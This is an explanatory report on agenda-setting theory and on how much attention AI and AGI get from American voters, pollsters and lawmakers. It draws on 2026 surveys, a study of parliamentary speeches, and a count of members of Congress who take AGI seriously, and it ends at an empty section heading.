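# Political attention to AI, public pressure, and government priorities on AGI in the United States and China

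## What does it mean for AI to be on a government's agenda?

A government's agenda is the short list of problems its officials are seriously working on at a given time. Artificial intelligence is on that list in both the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build most of the leading AI models. But "AI" covers many problems, including lost jobs, electricity bills near data centers, faked videos, military power, and the prospect of machines that can do most of the thinking people do. A government can work hard on some of these while doing little about others.

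Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Some officials use the term for a system roughly as able as an educated adult, others use it for one that beats the best expert in every field, and the usual Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A speech that mentions AGI is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker intends to do about it. In December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled several mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

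### Three agendas

Political scientists distinguish several agendas, and an issue can stay on one for years without reaching the next. The widest is the public agenda. *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes Roger Cobb and Charles Elder's standard definition of it as the issues that members of a political community commonly see as deserving attention and as falling within the government's proper authority. John Kingdon, the American political scientist whose 1984 book shaped this field, then distinguished two agendas among officials. According to the lecture notes in Knowt's *Agenda Setting (Week 7)*, the governmental agenda is whatever officials and those close to them are taking seriously at the moment, and the decision agenda is the smaller group of items on which they are about to decide.

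Job losses from AI are on the public agenda once people talk about them as something the government should handle. They reach the governmental agenda when, for example, a Senate committee starts holding hearings on them, and the decision agenda when a bill to address them is heading for a vote.

The lists are short because attention is scarce. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how small communities of specialists (agency staff, committee members, lobbyists, academics) deal with thousands of issues at the same time, mostly out of public view, while Congress and the president can take up only one or a few high-profile issues at once. A standards agency can draft a method for testing AI models without the president hearing of it, but a law that binds the largest AI companies probably needs the attention of Congress and the president.

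### How an issue gets as far as a decision

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which three "streams" of activity run more or less separately. Kingdon rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, ask for options and pick the best one.

In the problem stream, people compete to get a condition recognized as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often without a particular crisis in mind. A proposal survives if it looks technically workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and has some chance of winning over the public and elected officials. The politics stream is whatever makes officials willing to act: the national mood as they perceive it, pressure from interest groups, a new president, or a change of majority in Congress. Mallinson (2024), explaining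 the theory in a university lecture, says an issue reaches the decision agenda only when the streams join.

Kingdon used the term "window of opportunity" for the moment when a problem, a policy proposal and political conditions can come together. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Those who do use them are "policy entrepreneurs", who already have a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. For example, a think tank might spend years on a plan to license companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. When a scandal over chatbots and children breaks, its staff present licensing as the answer, although they designed it for another purpose. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution exists. This could make it harder for AGI to hold their attention, since specialists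 disagree about what a government ought to do about it.

There is some direct evidence of AI proposals failing at this step. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to 63 US federal AI strategy documents published between 2016 and 2020. The documents often named ethical concerns but often lacked specific measures to address them. Privacy concerns were more likely to lead to measures than concerns about inequality. Schiff tentatively suggests that officials believed privacy had technical fixes, while measures against inequality conflicted with American political values. The documents predate the chatbot boom that began in late 2022, so they are a poor guide to what officials want now, but they show that a government can name a concern without having a policy on it.

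*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply Kingdon's scheme, covering 66 countries, and discusses its use in both democracies and authoritarian states. It also repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that researchers use the scheme's terms without agreeing on their definitions. The scheme is more useful for identifying what may be missing than for predicting when a law will pass.

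### Events and frames

A focusing event is a visible event that draws attention to a problem. Most researchers of disaster policy use Thomas Birkland's definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out in full. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, the harm falls on a definable place or group, and officials learn of it at practically the same time as the public. An AI-run cyberattack that shut down every hospital in a city one morning would qualify.

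Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because many disasters do not change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups quickly promote their own explanations of the problem. A single event is usually not enough, and policy windows tend to open after several.

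Slow developments are harder to classify. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it was neither sudden nor local and experts had expected something like it. It still dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. In this respect, progress toward AGI looks more like a pandemic than an oil spill. It shows up mainly in what policy researchers call indicators, such as test scores, forecasts and spending figures. Indicators alone often fail to draw attention, though DeLeo and colleagues note that indicators can have much the same effect as an event when they accumulate fast enough.

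How people interpret an event depends on how it is framed. A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasizes one aspect of it and so suggests a remedy. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) identifies three frames in American discussion of AI. People who use the growth frame describe AI as a source of economic growth and tend to ask for research money and worker training. Those who use the ethics frame describe it as an ethical and social risk and tend to ask for regulation. Those who use the competition frame describe it as a contest that the United States could lose to China. Among 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, Schiff counted 417 that used the growth frame, 413 that used the ethics frame and 187 that used the competition frame. The hospital attack could fit any of the three, and each would lead Congress to consider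 a different bill.

### Salience, and who wins without it

Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, which is separate from their opinion on it. AI has low salience for a voter who tells a pollster that it needs much stricter rules but then chooses a candidate based on the price of groceries. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, stresses that salience is relative because people have limited time and mental energy. AI can lose salience because a war or a recession has started, even if no one has become less worried about it.

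This is why a large majority may exert little pressure. Take an invented district of 1,000 voters, of whom 700 favor mandatory safety tests for AI models and 100 oppose them. Suppose one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over the issue, and one opponent in five. A representative who backs the tests gains 7 votes and loses 20. The other 693 supporters show up in the poll and nowhere else. (Politicians do not know these numbers, of course. They guess, and organized groups work hard to influence the guess.)

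The political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory of business power on this kind of inattention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studies the rules on hostile corporate takeovers, which decide who controls companies and can lead to many workers losing their jobs. The public rarely paid attention to these rules, parties and legislatures mostly stayed away, and organized managers got to make them. The managers won through their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, which Culpepper gives far more weight than campaign donations. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), sums up the finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

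The accounting scandal at the American energy company Enron is an example of the change from quiet to loud. *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on Culpepper's book, recounts that accounting firms' conflicts of interest had been a dull technical matter. Once the public cared about them, the firms' quiet methods largely stopped working.

Much of AI policy resembles Culpepper's quiet cases. Few voters will ever form a view on how much computing power should make a model subject to a rule, which tests a company must run before release, or who sees the results. AI companies know more about these questions than almost any legislator. If Culpepper's theory applies to AI, we would expect the companies to get favorable rules as long as the public is not paying attention.

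Culpepper's argument about quiet politics may not fully apply to AI, because its evidence comes from corporate control. A decade later, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) added complications. Populist parties attack the deference to experts that quiet influence depends on. Business is often divided, and individual firms, especially the technology giants, now act for themselves where associations used to represent whole industries. Business also sometimes wins after an issue attracts public attention. When Swiss voters faced a proposed inheritance tax, business associations described it as a killer of small and medium-sized firms, the press adopted the description, and opinion turned against the tax.

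### Attention fades, and policy jumps

Public attention to an issue tends to fade. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists the five stages of the "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. First, the problem exists but few people notice it. Second, people become alarmed about it and enthusiastic about solving it. Third, they realize what real progress would require. Fourth, their interest declines. Fifth, the issue gets little attention, though usually more than before its discovery. Simonpoli (2023) draws the lesson that public attention seldom stays on an issue long enough to force effective change.

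Downs had relied on impressions, chiefly of the environmental movement, so Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government founded, replaced or closed an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five areas, including defense and welfare, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. A new agency can outlast the concern that produced it because it has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. Peters and Hogwood concede that reorganizing an agency is not the same as changing policy, but their result is more hopeful than Downs's account. Even brief public concern about AI could have long-term effects if it leads the government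 to create a lasting institution.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy follows a related pattern, barely changing for long periods and then changing abruptly. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, a community of specialists can hold a "policy monopoly" over its subject for as long as outsiders accept a favorable image of it. American nuclear power was associated with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage, new participants got involved and the monopoly began to collapse. Federal spending follows the same pattern. Across 60 budget categories from 1947 to 2003, most yearly changes were tiny, few were moderate, and more were enormous than a bell curve would predict.

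Crime policy in the late 1960s is an example of a jump. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not think anyone can say which of the three trends drove the others. Their theory also cannot predict which policy area will jump next, or when. A decade of little government attention to AGI would therefore not rule out a jump the following year.

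### From event to priority

These accounts suggest a chain through which public concern could become government action on AGI. An event occurs and news organizations cover it. The issue becomes more salient to voters, and politicians begin to see a risk in ignoring it. They put it on their agenda, and finally make it a priority that outsiders can observe in a law, a budget or the number of staff working on it.

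The last step is there because officials can talk about a problem without acting on it. In the same collection of essays, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared what Americans named as the country's most important problem with what officials did about each topic, over roughly the second half of the twentieth century. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was 0.37 for presidents' State of the Union speeches, 0.32 for congressional hearings, 0.30 for bills introduced and 0.13 for laws passed. The match also varied greatly by topic, from 0.51 for energy to 0.02, or almost no relationship, for science and technology. Correlations do not show who was following whom, but public priorities are evidently reflected much more reliably in speeches and hearings than in laws.

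Any step in this chain can fail. A dangerous failure inside an AI company may never become public, or reporters may cover it as a story about hospital security. Coverage may alarm voters for only two weeks. Voters who care a good deal may still have no candidate to punish if both parties hold the same position. Politicians who feel pressure may respond by acting on a related issue. For example, a lawmaker facing anger over a data center can change the rules on electricity rates without regulating the AI models running inside it. Even if an issue reaches the agenda, there may be no workable proposal, or opponents may have enough votes to block one. A new law may also change little. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programs.

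A president or a military can also make advanced AI a priority while the public is thinking about something else. Influence can also run in the other direction, because politicians' own speeches generate media coverage. Chinese leaders face no competitive national elections, so public concern would have to put pressure on them in some other way, such as through fear of unrest.

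## What about AI worries the public, and how much does it matter to voters?

Most Americans worry about AI, but very few name it among the issues that matter most to them. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

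The 25 percent in the title is the share of voters who think extinction is likely but leave AI out of their top two. Only about 2 percent of voters think extinction is likely and also put AI in their top two, or roughly one in thirteen of those who think it likely. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two do not think extinction is likely, so something else about AI presumably bothers them.

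It is too strong to say that voters "don't care", though, because each could pick two issues, and someone who feared AI but could not pay the rent might well have picked two others. Jain and a colleague explain this differently, saying that the danger stays theoretical for people who have not seen AI affect their own lives.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, compared 39 issues in January 2026. According to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, AI ranked 29th, but its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue.

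AI ranks even lower in surveys that let people answer in their own words. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) comes from a polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. On December 4–8, 2025, the center asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. Immigration came first, at 44 percent. AI was not in the top ten, and taxes came tenth, at 13 percent.

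The polling company Gallup (2026) asks a stricter question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, which runs to September 2026, has no row for AI. The nearest category is the advancement of computers and technology, which 1 percent of Americans named in August and September. In the same table, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living.

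Those figures may be too early to show the effect of the industry's own warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes how, by early October, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

Polls around the November 3 midterm elections had similar results. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI as concerns. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

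One prominent ranking of national problems does not measure concern about AI, because Pew Research Center did not include AI among the 13 problems it asked people to rate. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which covered 5,103 adults from April 20–26, 2026. The role of money in politics ranked first, with 74 percent calling it a very big problem.

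### How the form of the question changes the answer

Three of these polls show that measured concern about unemployment depends heavily on the form of the question. Pew asked people to rate unemployment on its own, and 36 percent called it a very big problem. AP-NORC asked people to name up to five problems in their own words, and 14 percent named jobs or unemployment. Gallup asked for the single most important problem, and 1 percent named unemployment. The polls date from different months, but the gaps between their results are probably far too large for timing to explain.

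Two AP-NORC polls that drew on the same panel of households show the same drop for AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24–28, 2026. Asked to rate the importance of various aims for the government's approach to AI, about 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. In response to the open question of December 2025, at most 13 percent named AI. Concern may have grown in the nine months between the polls, but Gallup's 1 percent in September suggests that most of the gap comes from the difference between the questions.

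Ratings are useful for comparing items, even though respondents can call every item very important. About as many people in the September poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, while only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The poll cannot show whether respondents care more about any of these items than about the price of food.

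An open question records what is already on someone's mind, so it is a better guide to salience, but concerns about AI can be counted under another category. A person whose electricity bill went up after a data center opened nearby may say "the cost of living", and some of Gallup's 17 percent could be people like that. So few people named jobs that this category can't include many who fear losing work to AI.

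On a closed list, people can choose only the issues the pollster included, and seeing an issue listed reminds them of it. A forced ranking, such as The Argument's top two, makes people trade issues off against each other, which is closer to what they do in a voting booth. But it discards everything below the top choices, so an issue that half the country ranks third and nobody ranks higher would score zero.

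Agree-disagree questions inflate support the most, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and found strong agreement in every country. The survey also included a harder test, which showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked them to rate both and choose one. Even proposals with the less popular features got ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The choices showed clearer preferences, with proposals aimed at safety beating those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or about 56 to 44.

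Mentioning AI in a question can also affect the answer. In Blue Rose's March 2026 survey of 6,594 people, 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52 percent were concerned when the question asked about losing a job without mentioning AI. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes jobs lost to AI.

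Small differences in question wording can also make opinion appear to shift when it has not. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found 49 percent of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area. Quinnipiac University, polling 1,397 adults in March, found 65 percent opposed to an AI data center in their community. Annenberg's question did not mention AI, and it allowed a neutral answer, which 30 percent chose. Gallup reported in May that seven in ten opposed a local AI data center, and Annenberg's next survey, in June and July, put opposition at 61 percent. Annenberg's own figure rose by 12 points between its two surveys, but combining all four results would suggest that opposition surged and then fell.

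### Which worries are widespread, and among whom

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful breakdown, because the center used the same wording to ask what type of impact people expect AI to have on many areas over the next ten years. The table gives the percentage who expect a somewhat or very negative impact, except in the last row, which gives opposition to new data centers. All the figures come from 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 2026, except household utility costs, which Annenberg asked 1,330 adults about in February and March.

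| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69 | 74 | 65 | 72 | 64 |
| Children's safety online | 61 | 66 | 57 | 66 | 57 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 66 | 50 | 69 | 50 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51 | 57 | 45 | 63 | 43 |
| Environmental protection | 48 | 58 | 37 | 67 | 35 |
| Household utility costs | 38 | 45 | 31 | 53 | 25 |
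| Oppose new data centers in their area | 61 | 69 | 54 | 70 | 57 |

Democrats are more negative than Republicans in every row of the table, and people under 30 are more negative than those over 65. People under 30 have also heard the most about AI. Annenberg interviewed only about 210 of them each time, so the figures for that age group are less certain than the rest. Privacy is the most widespread worry in the table, although it gets much less attention than jobs or loss of control in arguments about AGI.

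**Jobs.** CBS News (2026) found that 65 percent of 2,064 adults polled on May 13–15, 2026 expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the United States, rather than increase it or have no impact. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey covered by Semafor, nearly 80 percent expected fewer jobs over the next decade.

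People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs overall. Among employed Americans, 41 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center early in the year that they were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) puts the figure at 50 percent for employed Democrats and 32 percent for employed Republicans. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about employment in general, but those aged 30 to 49 worry most about their own jobs (44 percent, compared with 29 percent of adults under 30).

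**Electricity bills and data centers.** Household utility costs look like a minor concern in the table, partly because a quarter of respondents were unsure how AI would affect those costs. They matter much more when the issue is a data center. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 percent cited electricity costs as a reason for opposing one, and 64 percent cited water use.

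Data centers are also the issue on which opinion has changed most. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares the two surveys and finds almost no change in people's general expectations of AI or their demand for regulation. Opposition to local data centers rose over the same four months, including from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 41 to 57 percent among people aged 65 and over, two groups that had been relatively unconcerned about them. A different mix of respondents cannot account for the rise, because the same 1,241 people answered both surveys.

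Using AI does not seem to reduce opposition to local data centers much. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 64 percent opposed one, compared with 60 percent of heavy users. The two groups differed more on AI itself, which 54 percent of nonusers and 29 percent of heavy users expected to be bad for the country.

**Children and deepfakes.** Worry about children's safety online is high in both parties, which differ by nine points. Annenberg did not ask about deepfakes (convincing fake video, images or audio made with AI). Its closest question was about the accuracy of news and information online, on which younger people were 20 points more negative than older people.

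**Concentrated wealth.** In March, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people to choose between two statements about companies that profit from AI. Fifty-five percent agreed that these companies should not make unlimited profits and should be financially responsible for the American jobs that AI eliminates. Twenty-four percent said they should profit as much as the free market allows. Donald Trump's 2024 voters also preferred the first statement, by 46 percent to 30. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because phrases like "unlimited profits" favor the first statement and the firm was looking for persuasive messages. But the resentment is probably real. In a separate Blue Rose survey in December 2025, 64 percent agreed that things in America are rigged for the elite.

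**Loss of control and extinction.** Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. The 73 percent figure is much higher than The Argument's 27 percent because people can be concerned about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely.

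When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Fear of losing control of AI is therefore common, but it ranks below fear of how other people will use it.

Whether this fear divides the parties depends on what pollsters ask. Republicans apparently share Democrats' aim of human control but feel less alarmed. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September poll for The Economist, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

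### Demand for regulation, and doubts about who would do it

In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (80 percent), independents (61 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) said too little. In the spring survey, even among the small group who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 percent wanted more regulation.

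Support for regulating AI remains high when poll questions mention a drawback. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30 percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found nearly three-quarters in favor of slow, heavily regulated development in October 2025. The university's results are at least as favorable to regulation as the institute's, which might be suspected of bias because the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

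Many of the same Americans doubt that anyone will regulate AI well. A June 2026 Pew study found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it (University of Georgia, *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*). In AP-NORC's September poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but the Democrats had almost no advantage on the issue. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democratic Party more, 21 percent the Republican Party, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job.

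This weakens the political force of the demand for regulation, since voters who want stricter rules for AI have no obvious party to reward.

### How quickly salience can change

Jain compares AI to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion rights nationwide. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. In 2020, before the ruling, only 2 percent of Americans answering AP-NORC's open question listed abortion or women's rights among the problems they wanted the government to work on. The figure was 16 percent by December 2024, then fell to 4 percent a year later.

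If AI followed the same path as abortion, a single event could make a widely held opinion politically important within months, and the effect might fade within a few years. But by 2022 the parties had held opposing positions on abortion for decades, so voters knew whom to blame. After an AI disaster, voters would have much weaker ideas about which party was responsible, though politicians would no doubt quickly try to shape those ideas.

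### Other democracies

Many people outside the United States also want AI regulated. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed at least 2,000 people each in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Among the six democracies, support for regulation was highest in the United Kingdom and the United States and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India.

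Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences in the pooled results, but people who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job leaned less strongly toward safety than everyone else. Legislators and senior officials mostly come from that group, so they may underestimate how cautious voters are.

Good international data on the salience of AI are harder to find. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), the United States was one of only nine countries where politics was the most common answer.

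## Which AI questions do lawmakers spend their time on, and how often is AGI among them?

Lawmakers talk about AI much more than they did a few years ago, but they seldom talk about AGI. Members of the US Congress talk far more often about competition with China than about AGI, and state legislatures have mostly been passing laws on chatbots, consumer protection and data centers. By the best available estimate, about 20 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly taken AGI seriously by January 2026. About a third of those mainly wanted the United States to develop AGI before China.

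The evidence comes from records of hearings, speeches, public statements and laws. These activities are a better guide to politicians' priorities than their answers to pollsters, because they take time that could have gone to something else. None of the large datasets has a category for AGI, so they can only show how much attention AI gets overall, which puts an upper limit on attention to AGI. Anything more specific has to come from smaller and rougher sources.

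### Who testifies to Congress

The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then jumped to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI famous, and was 102 in 2025. These counts come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute.

The mix of witnesses has changed too. The table gives each group's share, with approximate numbers of people calculated from the percentages.

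| Witnesses from | 115th Congress (2017–2018) | 119th Congress (2025 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% (3) | 37% (38) |
| Academia | 26% (6) | 15% (15) |
| Government | 35% (8) | 10% (10) |
| Other, including nonprofits | 26% (6) | 38% (39) |

The early percentages are probably based on only about 23 witnesses, since all four are consistent with that total. More academics testified in 2025 than in 2017 and 2018 combined, but the number of company witnesses grew much faster. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the mixed "other" category is one percentage point larger.

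The choice of witnesses matters because most lawmakers rely on them to say which dangers are real and which remedies would work. Company witnesses often know the most, but they also have the most to lose from a strict rule. Culpepper found that lawmakers defer to companies in this way in quiet politics, but here they do so in public.

At a hearing in June 2025, for example, Representative Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied that it was too early to say and that the tests had to be designed first. He may well have been right, but such a rule could bind his company, and the panel had no academic or independent auditor who might have disagreed.

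Having more industry witnesses does not necessarily reduce discussion of AGI, because leaders of frontier AI companies discuss it more than almost anyone else. At the same hearing, Clark said that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Witnesses from a bank or a hospital chain would probably have discussed other topics.

Congressional hearings on general AI governance had the most witnesses between 2017 and 2025 (113), followed by those on national security and defense (74). Hearings on some of the public's main worries had far fewer. In the House, 15 witnesses appeared at hearings on education and the workforce and 3 at hearings on energy. These counts have no separate category for AGI, but a witness at a general governance hearing could have spent the whole time on it.

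### What parliaments say about AI and work

Speeches are a broader measure, because a lawmaker can give one without persuading a committee to hold a hearing. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, but not China.

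A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technology. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then processed each speech in its original language, without the speaker's party, and classified 5,317 as connecting the technology to work. It labeled each of these by whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and by what the speaker wanted done. A speech could get more than one label.

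The model's judgments are fairly reliable. A human coder checked whether 538 speeches concerned AI and work, and agreed with the model on 97.8 percent of them. A second coder checked 190 speeches chosen to be difficult and agreed on 85.8 percent.

The share of all speeches that matched the keywords rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all speeches that were about AI and work:

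- 2023: 1.06% × 18.0% = about 0.19%, or one speech in 520
- 2026: 1.70% × 33.8% = about 0.57%, or one speech in 175

Lawmakers' attention to AI and work tripled in about three years but was still tiny. The increase came more from their connecting AI to work than from their talking more about AI.

The same figures imply that at most 1.7 percent of speeches in early 2026 were about AGI, assuming that speeches about AGI nearly always contain one of the keywords. The real share must be much lower, because the keywords also matched speeches about ordinary automation and every other kind of AI policy.

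Chueri and Törnberg sorted what speakers wanted done about AI and work into four responses. Enabling and investing, which includes infrastructure and help for firms that adopt AI, made up 55.2 percent of the responses mentioned. Regulating and restricting made up 21.8 percent, and training workers 20.6 percent. Compensating people who lose out, for example through unemployment insurance, basic income or shorter working hours, made up just 2.3 percent. (All four are shares of responses in speeches about AI and work, so they say nothing about what lawmakers want from AI policy in general.)

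The low figure for compensation is surprising because much of the earlier research assumed that politicians would respond to automation by arguing over how to help its victims. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large enough group of identifiable losers. If they are right, lawmakers could discuss compensation much more once layoffs are visible.

Even when lawmakers proposed regulation, it often addressed issues other than control over AI in the workplace. Copyright and the protection of creative workers and media made up 36.1 percent of the proposed regulation, and safeguards against job loss made up 27.2 percent. The smallest category, at 13.0 percent, covered the use of algorithms to manage workers, human oversight, and protections for platform workers.

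Party families discussed AI and work about equally often, but their views differed greatly. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. About 80 to 86 percent of those from conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right described it as an opportunity, and about a third described it as a threat. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity at similar rates but favored investment over regulation. Greens leaned toward seeing a threat and split evenly between investment and regulation.

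Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, even though other research has found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Parties in government, which have the most power over AI policy, were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology.

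The study covers speeches in the main chamber. Members often aim these speeches at people outside the chamber, and the speeches are a poor guide to what becomes law.

### Which members of Congress take AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the only attempt to cover every member of Congress. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, then GPT-4o to score how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. Running the models cost about $300.

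According to the post, roughly 20 members of Congress were "AGI-pilled", internet slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The post names 21, about 4 percent of Congress. Claude found no substantial statements on AI from another 151 members, more than a quarter of the total.

The 21 are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. The post describes seven of them, including six Republicans, as mostly or only worried about losing a race to China. The other 14 have expressed some concern about safety, in a few cases tentatively. Three of the most concerned have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75.

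Most members who had said anything about AI, not just this group, brought up relations with China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China. Competition was the least common of the three frames in the tweets from 2017 to 2019 that Schiff coded, so it has probably become a larger part of Congress's discussion since then, although the methods are too different for a direct comparison.

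The scores are rough because language models are unreliable at placing people on a scale from 0 to 100, and *What Washington Says About AGI* calls its results noisy. Its author checked the quotations and some of the scores, but nobody repeated the exercise with different models. If the web search missed a politician's statements on AGI, the results would also look the same as if the politician had made none.

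Another weakness is that public statements may not match what members believe or how they vote. A reader who works in policy commented that some of the politicians who understand an issue best are the most beholden to special interests. Every bill has flaws, so a member can express concern about AI and still find a reason to vote against every bill that addresses it.

We can partly check the list against the June 2025 hearing. Representative Ritchie Torres described a race between the United States and China for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and said the winner would probably become the century's superpower. Representative Neal Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make in "the AGI world". Neither is among the 21. The list seems either to omit some members who have raised AGI or to require more than a few remarks at a hearing. The list is also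 almost a year old, and AI has advanced a great deal since January.

### How AGI comes up, and what competes with it

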